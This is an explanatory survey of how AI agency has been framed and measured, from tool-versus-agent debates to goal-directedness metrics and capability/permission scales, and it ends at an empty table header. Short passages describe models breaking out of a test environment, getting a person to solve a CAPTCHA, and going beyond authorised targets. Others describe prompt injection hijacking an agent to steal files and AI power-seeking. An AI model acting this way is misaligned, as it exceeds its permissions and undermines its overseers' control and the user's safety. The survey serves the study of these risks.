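Bostrom's types are all single systems. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that general capability doesn't require a single general system of any type. In his alternative, Comprehensive AI Services, each service does a bounded task, and together the services cover nearly everything people want done, including building new services.

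If a town wanted a bridge, one service would interpret the request and ask about anything unclear, others would survey the ground, calculate loads and estimate costs, and another would coordinate them. The council would choose among the designs. If no service could model the local soil, a development service would build and test one that could. Together, the services can take on new work, as an AGI can, but none of them needs a goal beyond its own task.

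Drexler gives translation as an example of a safe but possibly superintelligent service. Knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry helps with translation, so the system might need to know a great deal about the world, but it would still only turn one text into another. Training it for quality and efficiency would focus its computation on translating, because scheming about anything else would waste computation.

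Drexler applies the same reasoning to AI research. AI will gradually automate human tasks, including those that remain in AI research. Progress could therefore become very fast without any system that rewrites itself.

Drexler counts agents as one kind of service and expected them to exist. He expected people to hand over tactical control in markets and on battlefields, where fast reactions win. He thought they had much less reason to hand over strategic decisions, because the stakes are higher, speed matters less and people can evaluate the advice. Like Grace, he argues that a system can give excellent advice without being optimised to get it accepted, though he warns that competition may favour advice that is appealing for the wrong reasons.

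A set of bounded services could still together form an agent. If one service chooses objectives, another makes plans, a third carries them out and the cycle repeats, the system as a whole pursues goals even though no single service does. Drexler says that the conditions for avoiding this need further study. He also accepts that the services could help someone build a dangerous agent on purpose.

### Would agents outcompete tools?

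Gwern's essay, first written in 2016, argues that agents will outcompete tools for two reasons. They are worth more because they act, and they become more intelligent because they can choose what to learn from and what to compute.

#### The economic argument

Most people want a result rather than advice. A driver wants to reach the destination, and directions are only a means to that. Requiring a person to approve each step also slows the work. If people account for a share *h* of the time a job takes, even an infinitely fast AI can speed it up by at most 1 ÷ *h*. Gwern's example is a trading program whose human overseer causes half the delay, so making the program faster can at most double the overall speed.

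Human review also takes up a larger share of the total time as improvements make the AI faster. Five minutes of review adds little to an hour of machine work, but it is half the total when the machine needs only five minutes.

Speed isn't the only consideration, because reviewers catch mistakes. A review is worth having if:

chance of catching an error × cost of the error > cost of the review, including delay

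Suppose a review costs £5 and catches a serious error once in 1,000 decisions. If the error would cost £1,000, the review saves only £1 on average and a business will drop it, but if the error would cost £1 million, the review saves £1,000 and is well worth paying for. Gwern's argument is therefore convincing for frequent decisions where errors cost little, and much weaker for rare decisions where they cost a lot, which is roughly Drexler's distinction between tactics and strategy. A firm may still drop a worthwhile review if somebody else would pay for the error.

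Reviewers also become less useful as AI gets better. In "advanced chess", where people play with a computer's help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the machine to check for blunders. Later, players mostly picked from the machine's suggestions. From about 2007, by Gwern's account, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. Once reviewers introduce more errors than they catch, the left side of the inequality is negative and no business has a reason to keep them, however high the stakes.

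#### The learning argument

A learner that chooses its own examples can need far fewer than one that is given random examples. Suppose the task is to find the boundary on a line where every point to the left is labelled "no" and every point to the right "yes". Finding it to within a thousandth of the line's length takes on the order of 1,000 random examples. A learner that always asks about the middle of the remaining interval needs ten, because each answer halves the interval and 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

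Gwern finds choices like this at every level of AI. A network can choose which parts of an image to examine and how long to keep computing. A training program can choose which examples the network learns from, and a design program can choose the network's structure. DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves, but it went from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself and reaching positions that never appeared in the human games.

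This shows that making choices helps a system learn, but not that the finished system will be an agent in the sense that worries people. A program that decides which photograph to study next takes no action outside its training, and the classifier it produces only labels photographs. AlphaGo chose its own experience, but only within Go. The argument is stronger when the necessary data doesn't exist until something acts in the world. A recording of random robot-arm movements, for example, would contain almost no successful grips, so a robot has to try gripping things to learn how.

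Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof that the best agent must match or beat the best tool. An agent can always decide to do nothing but communicate, so its options include all of a tool's, and the best choice from a larger set is at least as good as the best choice from a smaller one. This is correct about what is possible, but training might not find the best agent, and Gwern grants that an agent needs enough data to learn when to stop acting. "Best" also means best by the measure the system is trained on. If that measure is slightly wrong, an agent's extra options include extra ways to score highly while doing harm. The proof is therefore a reason to expect agents to be more capable, but also to keep some systems as tools.

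*Tools want to become agents* reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. A planning tool asked for the best use of its owner's resources may identify itself as the most effective of them. Its best plan could then be for the owner to run it as an agent. Karnofsky's tool would only display this plan, and the owner could refuse. As in the economic argument, the outcome then depends on whether the owner can afford to refuse.

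### How language models became agents

Neither side's predictions fully match how language models became generally capable. GPT-3 gained broad capabilities by learning to predict a fixed collection of text, without acting in the world or choosing what to read. This supports Karnofsky's view that very capable software could simply produce answers, and counts against Gwern's claim that tools would be much less intelligent than agents.

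Karnofsky had wanted a tool that listed its options and scores for people to inspect, but GPT-3's calculations were almost unreadable. Gwern has since pointed out that a model can learn to behave like an agent by predicting text, because text is full of people pursuing goals. He writes that the danger of agent-like planning inside a tool seemed mostly theoretical to him until he saw how well GPT-3 could imitate an agent.

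Developers then trained these models to follow instructions and released them as chatbots, which people used mainly as oracles. The models understood requests better than some researchers had feared. In 2017, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had used the example of filling a cauldron to show how hard it is to give a machine a sensible goal. A machine that maximised the chance of a full cauldron might flood the room. A participant in the online discussion *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* (2023) argued that a robot controlled by a language model would probably just fill the cauldron, and stop if asked. Another replied that this would not help if somebody trained a system to pursue a simple goal relentlessly. Both may be right, since people could still build such a system even though the agents they were building at the time were more like the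 first participant's robot.

#### Adding a harness

Turning a chatbot into an agent took little code. A basic harness prompts the model for a command, runs it, adds the result to the conversation and repeats. In Karnofsky's terms, the harness replaces "explain" with "execute" and leaves the calculation unchanged. He was right that calculating an action can be separated from executing it, but this makes it easy to turn a tool into an agent as well as the reverse, and anyone who can run the model can do it.

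Gwern's economic argument held up well. In the 2023 discussion, one participant credited Karnofsky with partly foreseeing the boom in generative AI but thought Gwern was winning, because people were turning the models into agents as fast as they could to make money. *AGI isn't just a technology* also agrees with Gwern that people will build agents because agents can actually do things.

The early agents were unreliable and often lost track of long tasks. Gwern's essay suggests this is because a system that learns only from expert behaviour rarely encounters, in training, the situations its own mistakes will create. For example, Go programs trained purely on human games could respond badly to strategies so poor that no human in the data had played them. Similarly, an agent that makes an odd mistake in one step may have no good example to follow in the next.

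#### Training on longer tasks

Developers later addressed this with reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks. A model might try repeatedly to repair a program, with automatic tests scoring each attempt, and training would make the successful behaviour more likely. The model now learned from the results of its own actions, as Gwern had said the best systems would.

*Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that training AIs to be more effective also makes them more driven. In one of its examples, OpenAI's o1 broke out of its test environment to fix some broken tests. In another, an OpenAI model came up with a way to get a person to solve a CAPTCHA, the kind of puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. These cases are good evidence that models will find their own means to an end, but weaker evidence that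 they have lasting goals of their own, because people had set both tasks. That difference would matter little to anyone affected by the unauthorised actions of 2026.

#### Where the intelligence comes from

A defender of tools can reply that most of the capability still comes from a large predictor. On this view, tools and agents have complementary roles. Learning to predict a huge, fixed body of text is an efficient way to turn computing power into knowledge, and a small amount of further training and software applies that knowledge. In 2023, supporters of this view estimated that prediction accounted for 99.9% of the computation used to train GPT-3.5.

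The estimate is out of date, since developers now spend far more on reinforcement learning. It was also an imperfect guide to behaviour, because a small amount of training can greatly change what a model does with its knowledge. But the general view is still plausible. Reinforcement learning works on these models partly because they can already read, write and program, and Gwern himself calls it "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch". The evidence suggests that prediction gave the models most of their early breadth, while practice at acting made them dependable over long tasks.

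Drexler was also only partly right. He expected broad capability to come mostly from combining narrower systems, but a single model can now translate, program and answer medical questions. He was more accurate about how agents would arrive. Developers train a model, stop changing it and use it in many separate products, some of which are agents. These agents are one use of general capability and were not needed to create it.

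### One model, several labels

Like the autonomy levels of Morris and colleagues, Bostrom's types can vary from one use of a model to the next. Suppose a company uses one language model to look after its website:

- An engineer asks why a page loads slowly and reads the answer. The model is an oracle.
- The engineer tells it to fix the page. It edits the code and waits for another instruction, as a genie would.
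- The company leaves it running, with orders to keep the site fast and permission to change whatever it likes. It is now a sovereign, although a humble one.

In such cases the label describes the deployment, so it can change while the software stays the same. If the engineer starts approving every edit without reading it, the model is making the decisions, even though the approval button is still there. Gwern saw signs of this in the American drone programme, where operational pressure seemed to be turning human operators into rubber stamps.

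Even Karnofsky's original example, Google Maps, is disputed. Gwern argues that Google doubtless tests different versions of it to see which gets the most use. Drivers follow its directions, which changes the traffic, and their phones send back new data. He calls the result a "secret agent" whose hidden goal is usage and advertising revenue. Karnofsky could fairly answer that the route-finding program has no such goal, but Gwern is describing a larger system that also includes the company and millions of drivers.

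The deployment determines how much oversight a system has, but some of what people mean by agency comes at least partly from the model, such as Sol's tendency to go beyond its authorised target. A product label wouldn't reveal such tendencies, so researchers have tried to define and measure degrees of agency directly.

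## How can degrees of agency be defined and measured?

Researchers have defined agency in at least three ways. One is to check whether assuming the system has a goal predicts its behaviour well. Another is to check whether the system would behave differently if its actions had different effects. The third is to list the components of agency and grade the system on each. These approaches can give different results, even for a simple system like a thermostat.

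### Does a goal predict the behaviour?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we may attribute beliefs and goals to a thing when doing so helps us predict what it will do. He called this the intentional stance, as opposed to the physical stance, in which we make predictions from the thing's physical makeup and the laws of physics. Newton's laws explain why a thrown stone follows a curve, and "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't. But "it wants to win" is far more useful for predicting a chess program's moves than a description of its circuits.

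Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this idea into a calculation. They compare two descriptions of the same system. A "device" follows a rule that links inputs to outputs, while an "agent" acts to achieve some goal. They treat the two as equally likely at first, then watch what the system does and apply Bayes' rule:

P(agent) = G ÷ (G + D)

G is the probability of the observed actions averaged over all the goals the system might have, and D is their probability averaged over all the rules it might follow. In the most general version, the weight of each goal or rule in these averages halves with each extra bit needed to describe it, as in Legg and Hutter's formula. If a goal and a rule predict the actions equally well but the goal takes 10 fewer bits to state, the odds favour an agent by about 1,000 to 1.

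For a thermostat, the rule is "if the room is colder than the setting, turn on the heating", and the goal is "keep the room close to the setting". The two descriptions are about equally long and predict the same behaviour, so the probability that the thermostat is an agent is roughly 50%. Dennett considered it the simplest artefact to which the intentional stance could apply.

A language-model agent that repairs a computer program gets a much higher probability of being an agent. It might read an error message, find the faulty line, edit it and run the tests. Stating its rule in full would take billions of parameters, while the goal "make the tests pass" is one short phrase. Orseau and colleagues make the same point about the network that proposed AlphaGo's moves, which played well even without searching ahead. But "write what a competent programmer would write next" is also short and might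 predict the repairs almost as well. An observer who thought of that rule would be less sure that the model was an agent.

A system can reach a goal efficiently and still look more like a device than an agent. Orseau and colleagues demonstrated their method on a grid with four coloured balloons, where an agent heads for one of the balloons and a device reacts only to its last move and the square in front of it. In a simpler case with one balloon and no walls in the way, an object that is already moving right and continues straight for ten squares to the balloon has a 99% probability of being an agent under their formulas. If it instead alternates between up and right to reach a balloon diagonally above it in ten moves, the probability is only 36%, although no route is shorter. At nine of the ten steps, up and right are equally good ways to reach the balloon, so the next move can be predicted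 from a rule of alternating but not from the goal.

#### Degrees of goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much better a goal predicts behaviour than random guessing does. In their main example, a mouse has cheese either to its left or to its right and runs one way or the other. For a single choice like this, the score is:

score = average log-probability of the action, predicted from the goal − average log-probability under random guessing

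If the mouse runs to the cheese 80% of the time, the two averages are −0.50 and −0.69, so the score is 0.19. If it always runs to the cheese, the score is 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69, the maximum for two options. To allow for imperfect agents, the prediction is based on behaviour that is as random as possible for a given level of success. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because failing every time is as unlikely to happen by accident as succeeding every time.

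A thermostat that always chooses correctly between heating and not heating also scores 0.69 per decision. It looks fully goal-directed by this measure but only borderline by the other, because MacDermott and colleagues compare the goal with random behaviour, while Orseau and colleagues compare it with a rule. A coding agent that always picked the best of 1,000 commands would score 6.9 per decision, ten times as much as the thermostat, because a larger choice of actions allows stronger evidence for a goal. The score measures the strength of that evidence, not how hard the system pursues the goal.

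Almost anything can be described as having a goal, which is a serious problem for both methods. For example, a program that could print A or B but always prints A scores 0.69, as high as the best mouse, because the goal of printing A predicts its behaviour perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system always scores zero for a goal it can't affect, but that doesn't rule out this program, because it affects what it prints.

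The usual solution is to decide in advance which goals to consider. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which applies Orseau's method to another grid, counts reaching each accessible square as a possible goal. This excludes contrived goals such as "turn left at every third step". But a system whose real goal isn't on the list may look like a device.

### Would the system adapt?

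*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives a definition that deals better with the program that prints A. It defines agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their policy (how they choose actions) if their actions influenced the world differently. The program would go on printing A even if doing so began to delete the user's files, so it isn't an agent by this definition. Kenton and colleagues proposed the definition because safety analysts often assumed, without much justification, which parts of a system were agents, and wrong assumptions led to wrong conclusions about safety.

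Suppose an electrician connects a thermostat to an air conditioner by mistake, so that its "heat" signal cools the room. The thermostat keeps sending the signal as the room gets colder, so it fails this test. The thermostat and its owner together would pass, because the owner would notice the cold and have the wiring fixed.

Suppose someone alters a coding agent's tools so that the save command restores the old version of a file instead. A capable agent would probably notice that its edit had disappeared and find another way to save it. Whether it passes the test depends on what counts as a change of policy. The model's parameters are the same as before, and it tries another command only because its input now includes evidence that the first one failed. The thermostat also responds to its input, and if the radiator were half as powerful, it would leave the heat on for longer without any change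 to its rule.

Whoever applies the test has to decide whether the policy is the fixed rule or the behaviour it produces. MacDermott and colleagues point out that Kenton's method requires people to label by hand which variables are mechanisms, such as a system's policy, and which are ordinary events. They also note that the method only sorts systems into agents and non-agents. A tester could measure degrees of agency by changing the environment in many ways and counting the changes a system copes with. A good coding agent would cope with far more changes than a thermostat.

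### Measuring goal-directedness in language models

A model that fails at a task may lack the ability, or it may have the ability and not use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as the tendency to use one's available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as:

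goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of abilities − random result)

Suppose a model has to build a tall tower. Stacking blocks at random would reach 15 cm, full use of the model's abilities would reach 18 cm, and the model actually reaches 17 cm. It gains 2 of the 3 cm it could have gained over random stacking, so its goal-directedness is about 0.67. A weak model can score 1 by doing as well as its abilities allow.

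The experiments used simulated blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. A model could measure a block as often as it liked, but the readings had random errors of about 10%, so it needed several to get a good estimate. There were four tasks:

- Build the tallest possible tower from two blocks.
- Given the heights, divide the blocks into two towers as equal as possible.
- Build those towers, with a 20% chance that any action is replaced by a random one and a 20% chance of an irrelevant Wikipedia passage in each update.
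- Do the same without being told the heights.

Everitt and colleagues also tested the skills each task required, such as estimating the height of one block, and used the results to simulate how well each model would do if it fully applied those skills. They ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic 30 times on each task with three, four and five blocks.

Most of the models did not fully use their abilities. They all took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but didn't. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a specified set of towers but did no better than the other models when it also had to work out which towers to build. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but they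 remained well below what it would have achieved by fully using its abilities.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Ranking them by their persistence in rebuilding a tower that kept falling gave a similar order, apart from the Gemini models. This suggests that the score reflects a fairly stable property of each model. But all the evidence comes from one toy environment and models that are now old. Everitt and colleagues had to leave out reasoning models because they often made up the environment's responses.

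A low score can also result from a competing goal. Developers may train models to keep their answers short, so a model that stops measuring early may be pursuing brevity. A high score doesn't show that a system has much agency either. A thermostat would score 1 at keeping a room warm, because it makes full use of the only ability it has. The score is most useful when one already knows that a system is capable and wants to know how much of its capability it will apply.

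#### Looking inside the model

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, compared a model's behaviour with its internal activity. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, text maps of square grids and had it move to a goal one step at a time. The grids were 7 to 15 squares wide and ranged from open spaces to mazes. The model chose the best available move 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% of the time on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, so the model wasn't simply following a habit such as moving right.

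When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door but left the key, which was no longer needed, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. They suggest that the model had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games. If so, its behaviour reflected both the goal in its instructions and this learned association.

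A small network, known as a probe, was then trained to identify the contents of each square from the model's internal activity. The probe was right about 70% of the time, and was most accurate at finding the goal and the model's own position. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were the best available on the map the probe recovered. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9% were correct on the recovered map.

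Many of the model's errors may therefore have come from a mistaken picture of the grid rather than a weak pursuit of the goal. The evidence for this is only moderate. There are four possible moves and often two are equally good, so some mistakes would match the recovered map by chance. The probe also shows that information is present without showing that the model uses it. The model's choices didn't change when Arghal and colleagues replaced the activity in one layer of the network at a time, only when they altered every layer at once.

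Looking inside a model could help address some objections to purely behavioural tests. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that such tests struggle with vague or coarse goals, uncertainty and situations involving several agents. Suppose a company tells an agent to "improve the website" and the agent deletes an old page. The instruction is too vague to settle whether the deletion was progress towards a tidier site or a failure to preserve useful information. Researchers could tell if they were able to read the agent's goal from its internal activity. The grid experiments are far from this, since they recovered a map and some upcoming moves for a goal that the researchers had chosen.

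### The components of agency

Instead of measuring agency as a single quantity, some researchers list its components. Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, identify four characteristics that tend to make a system more agentic:

- **Underspecification:** the system can achieve a goal without instructions on how to do it.
- **Directness of impact:** its actions affect the world without a person in between.
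- **Goal-directedness:** it acts as though it were pursuing a particular objective.
- **Long-term planning:** it makes decisions that depend on one another over a long period.

A thermostat has a direct impact and a clear objective, but it doesn't plan, and its designers specified exactly how to achieve that objective. A coding agent that works unsupervised can have all four characteristics to a high degree.

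Wissuchek and Zschech (2025), in *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems*, give a different list: interactivity, autonomy, adaptability and normativity, which means that goals guide the system's behaviour. They combined an older account that required learning but not goals with another that required goals but not learning. Unlike Chan's list, theirs requires some learning, so a system that plans well but never improves with experience could rate higher on Chan's.

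One can also divide agency by function. An agent needs goals, situational awareness (an understanding of its circumstances), planning capacity and implementation capacity (the ability to act). These functions don't have to be in the same system. For example, a shop manager might set a sales target while a database records what is in stock, a language model works out what to order, and a simple program places the orders. None of these has all four functions, but together they can pursue the target. Testing the language model alone would miss much of the agency, as would testing a single service in one of Drexler's combinations of bounded services.

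#### Four dimensions

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) grades systems on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Its autonomy scale is adapted from one for self-driving cars.

| Level | What the system can do |
|---|---|
| A.0: None | Acts only as the principal dictates |
| A.1: Restricted | Does one automated task, with everything else under direct oversight |
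| A.2: Partial | Does a range of tasks, while the principal stays engaged and ready to take over |
| A.3: Intermediate | Does most tasks independently, but needs the principal's input on critical decisions |
| A.4: High | Does all tasks independently in certain circumstances, with oversight outside them |
| A.5: Full | Does all tasks without oversight or control |

Efficacy combines how much a system can change its environment with how consequential that environment is. A system that only observes is at E.0, and one with nearly complete control over a physical environment is at E.5. Goal complexity starts at GC.0, for a system with no goal. At GC.4, a system can break a complex goal into many subgoals and balance them against one another, and at GC.5 it can also generate its own goals without limit. Generality runs from G.0, for no ability, to G.5, for the ability to do every human cognitive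 task.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel profiled AlphaGo, ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, and Waymo's self-driving cars. A more recent system is OpenClaw, an open-source agent that spread rapidly in early 2026. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) report in *ASTELD* that it connects a language model to a user's computer through messaging apps, and can run commands, change files and call other services. These abilities let it write, run and repair programs, though it isn't only a coding agent. The last two rows of the table are estimates for OpenClaw maintaining a website in two set-ups.

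| System | Generality | Goal complexity | Autonomy | Efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | G.1 | GC.2 | A.3 | E.1 |
| Waymo car | G.2 | GC.4 | A.4 | E.4 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | G.3 | GC.3 | A.2 | E.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | G.3 | GC.4 | A.3 | E.3 |
| OpenClaw on a test copy of the site, with an engineer watching | G.3 | GC.4 | A.2 | E.2 |
| OpenClaw on the live site, unsupervised unless something goes wrong | G.3 | GC.4 | A.4 | E.3 |

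The Waymo car is less general than ChatGPT-3.5 but higher on the other three dimensions, so a fairly narrow system can have considerable agency. The OpenClaw rows differ in autonomy and efficacy even though the software is the same, which fits Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's point that one model's profile can vary hugely with its tools and environment. OpenClaw also works with different language models, so replacing a strong model with a weak one could lower its goal complexity and generality. A profile is therefore incomplete unless it names the model, the harness and the deployment.

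Efficacy is the hardest part of the OpenClaw profile to judge. The scheme distinguishes simulated, physical, and "mediated" environments, the last being those in which the system affects the outside world only through people. A live website fits none of these, since OpenClaw can change it directly. Level E.3 is the closest match because Kasirzadeh and Gabriel assigned it to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which could also act directly through other software. They describe the efficacy levels as rough guides that need refining.

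The source of OpenClaw's goals can also change during a task. Li and colleagues warn that when an agent can read private data, takes in untrusted material and can contact outside services, malicious instructions hidden in that material can take control of it. It might then use the same planning ability and tools to steal the user's files. Its profile would still be A.4, E.3, GC.4 and G.3, even though it was now pursuing an attacker's goals.

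### What a system can do and what it may do

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's autonomy scale combines ability with oversight, which makes some systems hard to place. A thermostat can do only one automated task, which suggests A.1, but it does everything it was built for without supervision, which suggests A.5.

Other scales define "autonomy" differently. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) uses an older scale with three levels: achieving set objectives, adapting to changes in the environment, and developing one's own objectives. A warehouse robot could run for years without supervision and never get past the second level. Morris and colleagues' autonomy scale instead describes how people and an AI divide the work.

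*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil, 2026) uses two separate scales for an AI agent's ability and its authority. It compares the agent to an employee who could do a job alone but still needs a manager's approval.

| Level | Capability: what the system can do | Permission: what it may do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Return a result when called | Do a small task each time a person calls it |
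| 2 | Reason well enough to help with decisions | Give advice, while people take all the actions |
| 3 | Plan and use tools to complete a task that people define | Act under supervision, with approval, a way to undo its actions or other safeguards |
| 4 | Plan and complete open-ended work from a goal | Pursue a goal within fixed limits, without approval of each step |
| 5 | Run an entire operation, monitoring and adapting as it goes | Make and carry out decisions within policies that people have set |

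Zheng and colleagues place the most advanced coding agents at capability level 4. A company could still limit such an agent to permission level 2 by having it suggest edits for engineers to make. After adding a reliable way to reverse mistakes, the company could raise the permission to level 3 without having to reassess what the agent can do.

ExxonMobil has done something similar with two systems. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It has capability level 4, but the company gives it permission level 3 because an unsupervised repair could corrupt other data. The other helps engineers interpret about 20,000 field reports a year. It has capability level 3 but is only allowed to give advice, because wrong decisions about oil-field equipment can endanger people and often can't be reversed.

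In the data-repair system, agency is spread over several components. Each of its specialised agents has capability level 3. A supervising agent passes work between them, so that one finds a gap, another diagnoses the cause and a third starts the repair. Zheng and colleagues put the combined system at level 4 because it can pursue the whole goal of finding and fixing gaps. A safety review that checked each agent separately would have underestimated the combined system.

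Their framework has had little testing outside the company, and they say they still need to study how much reviewers' judgements vary. For example, they say some people might consider OpenClaw close to capability level 5. Their rule that permission should never exceed capability is only advice, so an owner can still give a poor system complete control of a computer. An unreliable agent with that much access could do more damage than a capable one that only makes suggestions.

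Permission also limits an agent only if something enforces it. For instance, GPT-5.6 Sol often went beyond its authorised target when OpenAI tested it without production safeguards. An instruction to leave a server alone works only if the agent cooperates, whereas withholding the password gives some protection even if it doesn't.

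## Is planning ability the property that matters?

An agent has to plan how to reach a goal and then carry out the plan. Some researchers think most of the danger comes from the planning. On this view, one should classify AI systems by how well they can plan in the real world, whether or not they carry out their plans. The number of tasks a system can do and whether it seems to want anything wouldn't affect its class.

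AlphaFold would rank at the bottom by planning ability, since it predicts protein structures and does not plan. A route planner would rank a little higher. A language model that could write a workable plan for taking over a company would rank far above both, even if it had only ever produced text.

Finding a good plan takes ability because good plans are rare. A task with 30 steps and 20 options at each step has 20³⁰ possible sequences, or about 10³⁹, and almost all of them achieve nothing. No system can try them all, so a planning system needs accurate knowledge of what each action would lead to. The same knowledge would help it find sequences that do harm.

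### Planning for imaginary situations

Ngo and Yudkowsky argued about whether planning ability is the property that matters in the second of their September 2021 conversations. Ngo asked about a system that makes much better plans than any human but only writes them down for people to read. Yudkowsky asked how it would choose which plans to write. He said that if a superintelligent system designs a nanomachine, it makes no obvious difference to safety whether the system sends the DNA sequence straight to a laboratory or a person retypes it into an email.

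Ngo expected Yudkowsky to say that training would go wrong, because developers would reward plans that people liked and the system would learn to seek approval. Yudkowsky replied that the problem remains even if developers get exactly what they ask for, because a plan that works is a path to a particular outcome, regardless of what produced the plan. To illustrate this, he imagined a malfunctioning time machine that emits whatever outputs will lead to more paperclips. The machine has no thoughts or motives, but its outputs will kill its operators if that would lead to more paperclips.

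Ngo then described a more specific system, which takes a situation and a goal and returns a plan for getting from one to the other. People give it a situation they aren't in, such as a famine in an invented country. Ngo thought this planner differed from an agent that pursues goals in its own situation. As he later put it, a "consequentialist" in their sense of the word has problem-solving skills and also uses them to choose actions that achieve its goals. The planner would have the skills but wouldn't use them that way.

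Yudkowsky accepted that the idea was coherent and that such a system would be "noticeably less dangerous though still dangerous". But he gave several reasons not to rely on it:

- Training might not produce it. Developers could reward good plans for imaginary situations and get a system that also cares about real ones, much as natural selection rewarded reproduction and produced people who care about other things.
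- A plan that would kill or mislead its operators in the imaginary situation might do the same to the real people reading it.
- Somebody could describe the actual world and ask for a plan. The system would then be as dangerous as the agent, although nothing inside it had changed.

The last reason matters most for classification. If a system can go from safe to dangerous when someone types in a different description, its lack of motives was not what made it safe. Yudkowsky concluded that the danger came from "the structure of planning", not from whether the system cares about reality.

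One reader of the exchange illustrated this with an imaginary text predictor, like GPT-3 but perfectly accurate. Given the opening of a paper that solves AI alignment, it would write the rest. It would do equally well with the opening of a story about what a malevolent superintelligence did in our present situation. It must therefore contain an accurate model of such an agent, and would in effect become one if somebody connected its output to something that could act.

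### Printing a plan and carrying it out

Soares, who was moderating, pointed out that some readers would still see a difference between describing a plan and executing it. Yudkowsky agreed that there was one, but said the planner was "only one line of outer shell command away" from the dangerous system. Later experience with language models supported his point, since turning them into agents took very little code.

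The difference between a system that only plans and one that also acts can be worth keeping, even if it is small. Starting a parked car takes only a turn of the key, but parents still keep the key away from a toddler. As long as a person reads each plan before anything happens, they can reject it. This helps the careful owner of a single system, but it helps much less if thousands of people have copies, because any of them could add the line of code that makes the system act on its plans.

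How much it helps to read the plan first also depends on what goes wrong. If the plan is designed to cause harm while looking like a good answer, reading it helps only if the reader understands it well enough to notice. If the plan is exactly what people asked for but does harm because they forgot to mention something, they may overlook the same thing when they read it. If the system misbehaves while it is still searching for a plan, for example by breaking out of its computer, reading the plan comes too late to prevent that.

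Ngo hoped the harmful part of a plan could be made small. He thought one part of a plan might help the people who carry it out while another part worked against them, and that developers could train the system to give only broad outlines. He admitted the two parts weren't fundamentally different and probably couldn't be separated. But a system might spend 99% of its time on the problem and only 1% on manipulating people.

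Yudkowsky replied that a system designing nanomachines would be lethal if it spent 1% of its thinking on how to kill its operators, since that would be ten hours out of every 1,000. He said the share would have to be so small that the system never finished working out how to do it.

He was no more impressed by broad outlines. He could easily write a program that safely printed the plan "Hey Richard, go save the world!", but the difficulty is all in the details. If people could work those out, they wouldn't need the AI. Otherwise, the AI would have to understand many complicated things to come up with a useful plan, and that understanding would make it dangerous.

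This dilemma is less strict than it looks, because some short answers are hard to find but easy to use. The name of the right catalyst might save chemists ten years of experiments, and a single name leaves little room for manipulation. But short answers only limit how the system can affect its readers, not its capabilities, so Yudkowsky could still object that a system able to find the catalyst might also be able to find a poison.

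Ngo and Yudkowsky were partly talking about different systems. Ngo had in mind AIs just intelligent enough to do research that people couldn't. Yudkowsky agreed that existing AIs beat humans at many tasks without having a search general enough even to try to take over the world. He said the ability to learn new domains was part of what separates a human-level chess player from something that could colonise the galaxy. A beaver can build dams without being able to learn engineering in general. Yudkowsky thought an AI might conceivably design nanomachines in the same specialised way, but he didn't know how to build such an AI and didn't expect developers to get one by default.

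### Carlsmith's three properties

Planning is one of three conditions in a category that Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, uses to pick out the systems he is most worried about:

- **Advanced capability:** the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion.
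- **Agentic planning:** it uses models of the world to work out how to reach its objectives, and then acts on the resulting plans.
- **Strategic awareness:** those models represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and the environment.

Carlsmith chose these conditions because his argument about power-seeking depends on them. Power is useful for almost any objective, so a system that plans and understands power may have a reason to seek it. Its attempts to do so are worrying if it is also very good at something that brings power.

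The conditions don't require AGI, and a single skill such as hacking could satisfy the first one. Carlsmith thinks the usual contrast between AGI and narrow AI makes it too easy to confuse the ability to learn tasks with the ability to perform them. He set his standard low on purpose, so some systems that meet it might not be very threatening. He doubts that any threshold of capability is both necessary and sufficient for danger.

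Strategic awareness is a matter of degree, but Carlsmith gives a rough test. The system should be able to work out, about as well as a human could, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off. It must also use this knowledge in its plans.

The table applies the three conditions to several systems. Carlsmith made most of the judgements about planning and awareness in the first four rows, and the others follow from his definitions.

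| System | Advanced capability | Agentic planning | Strategic awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
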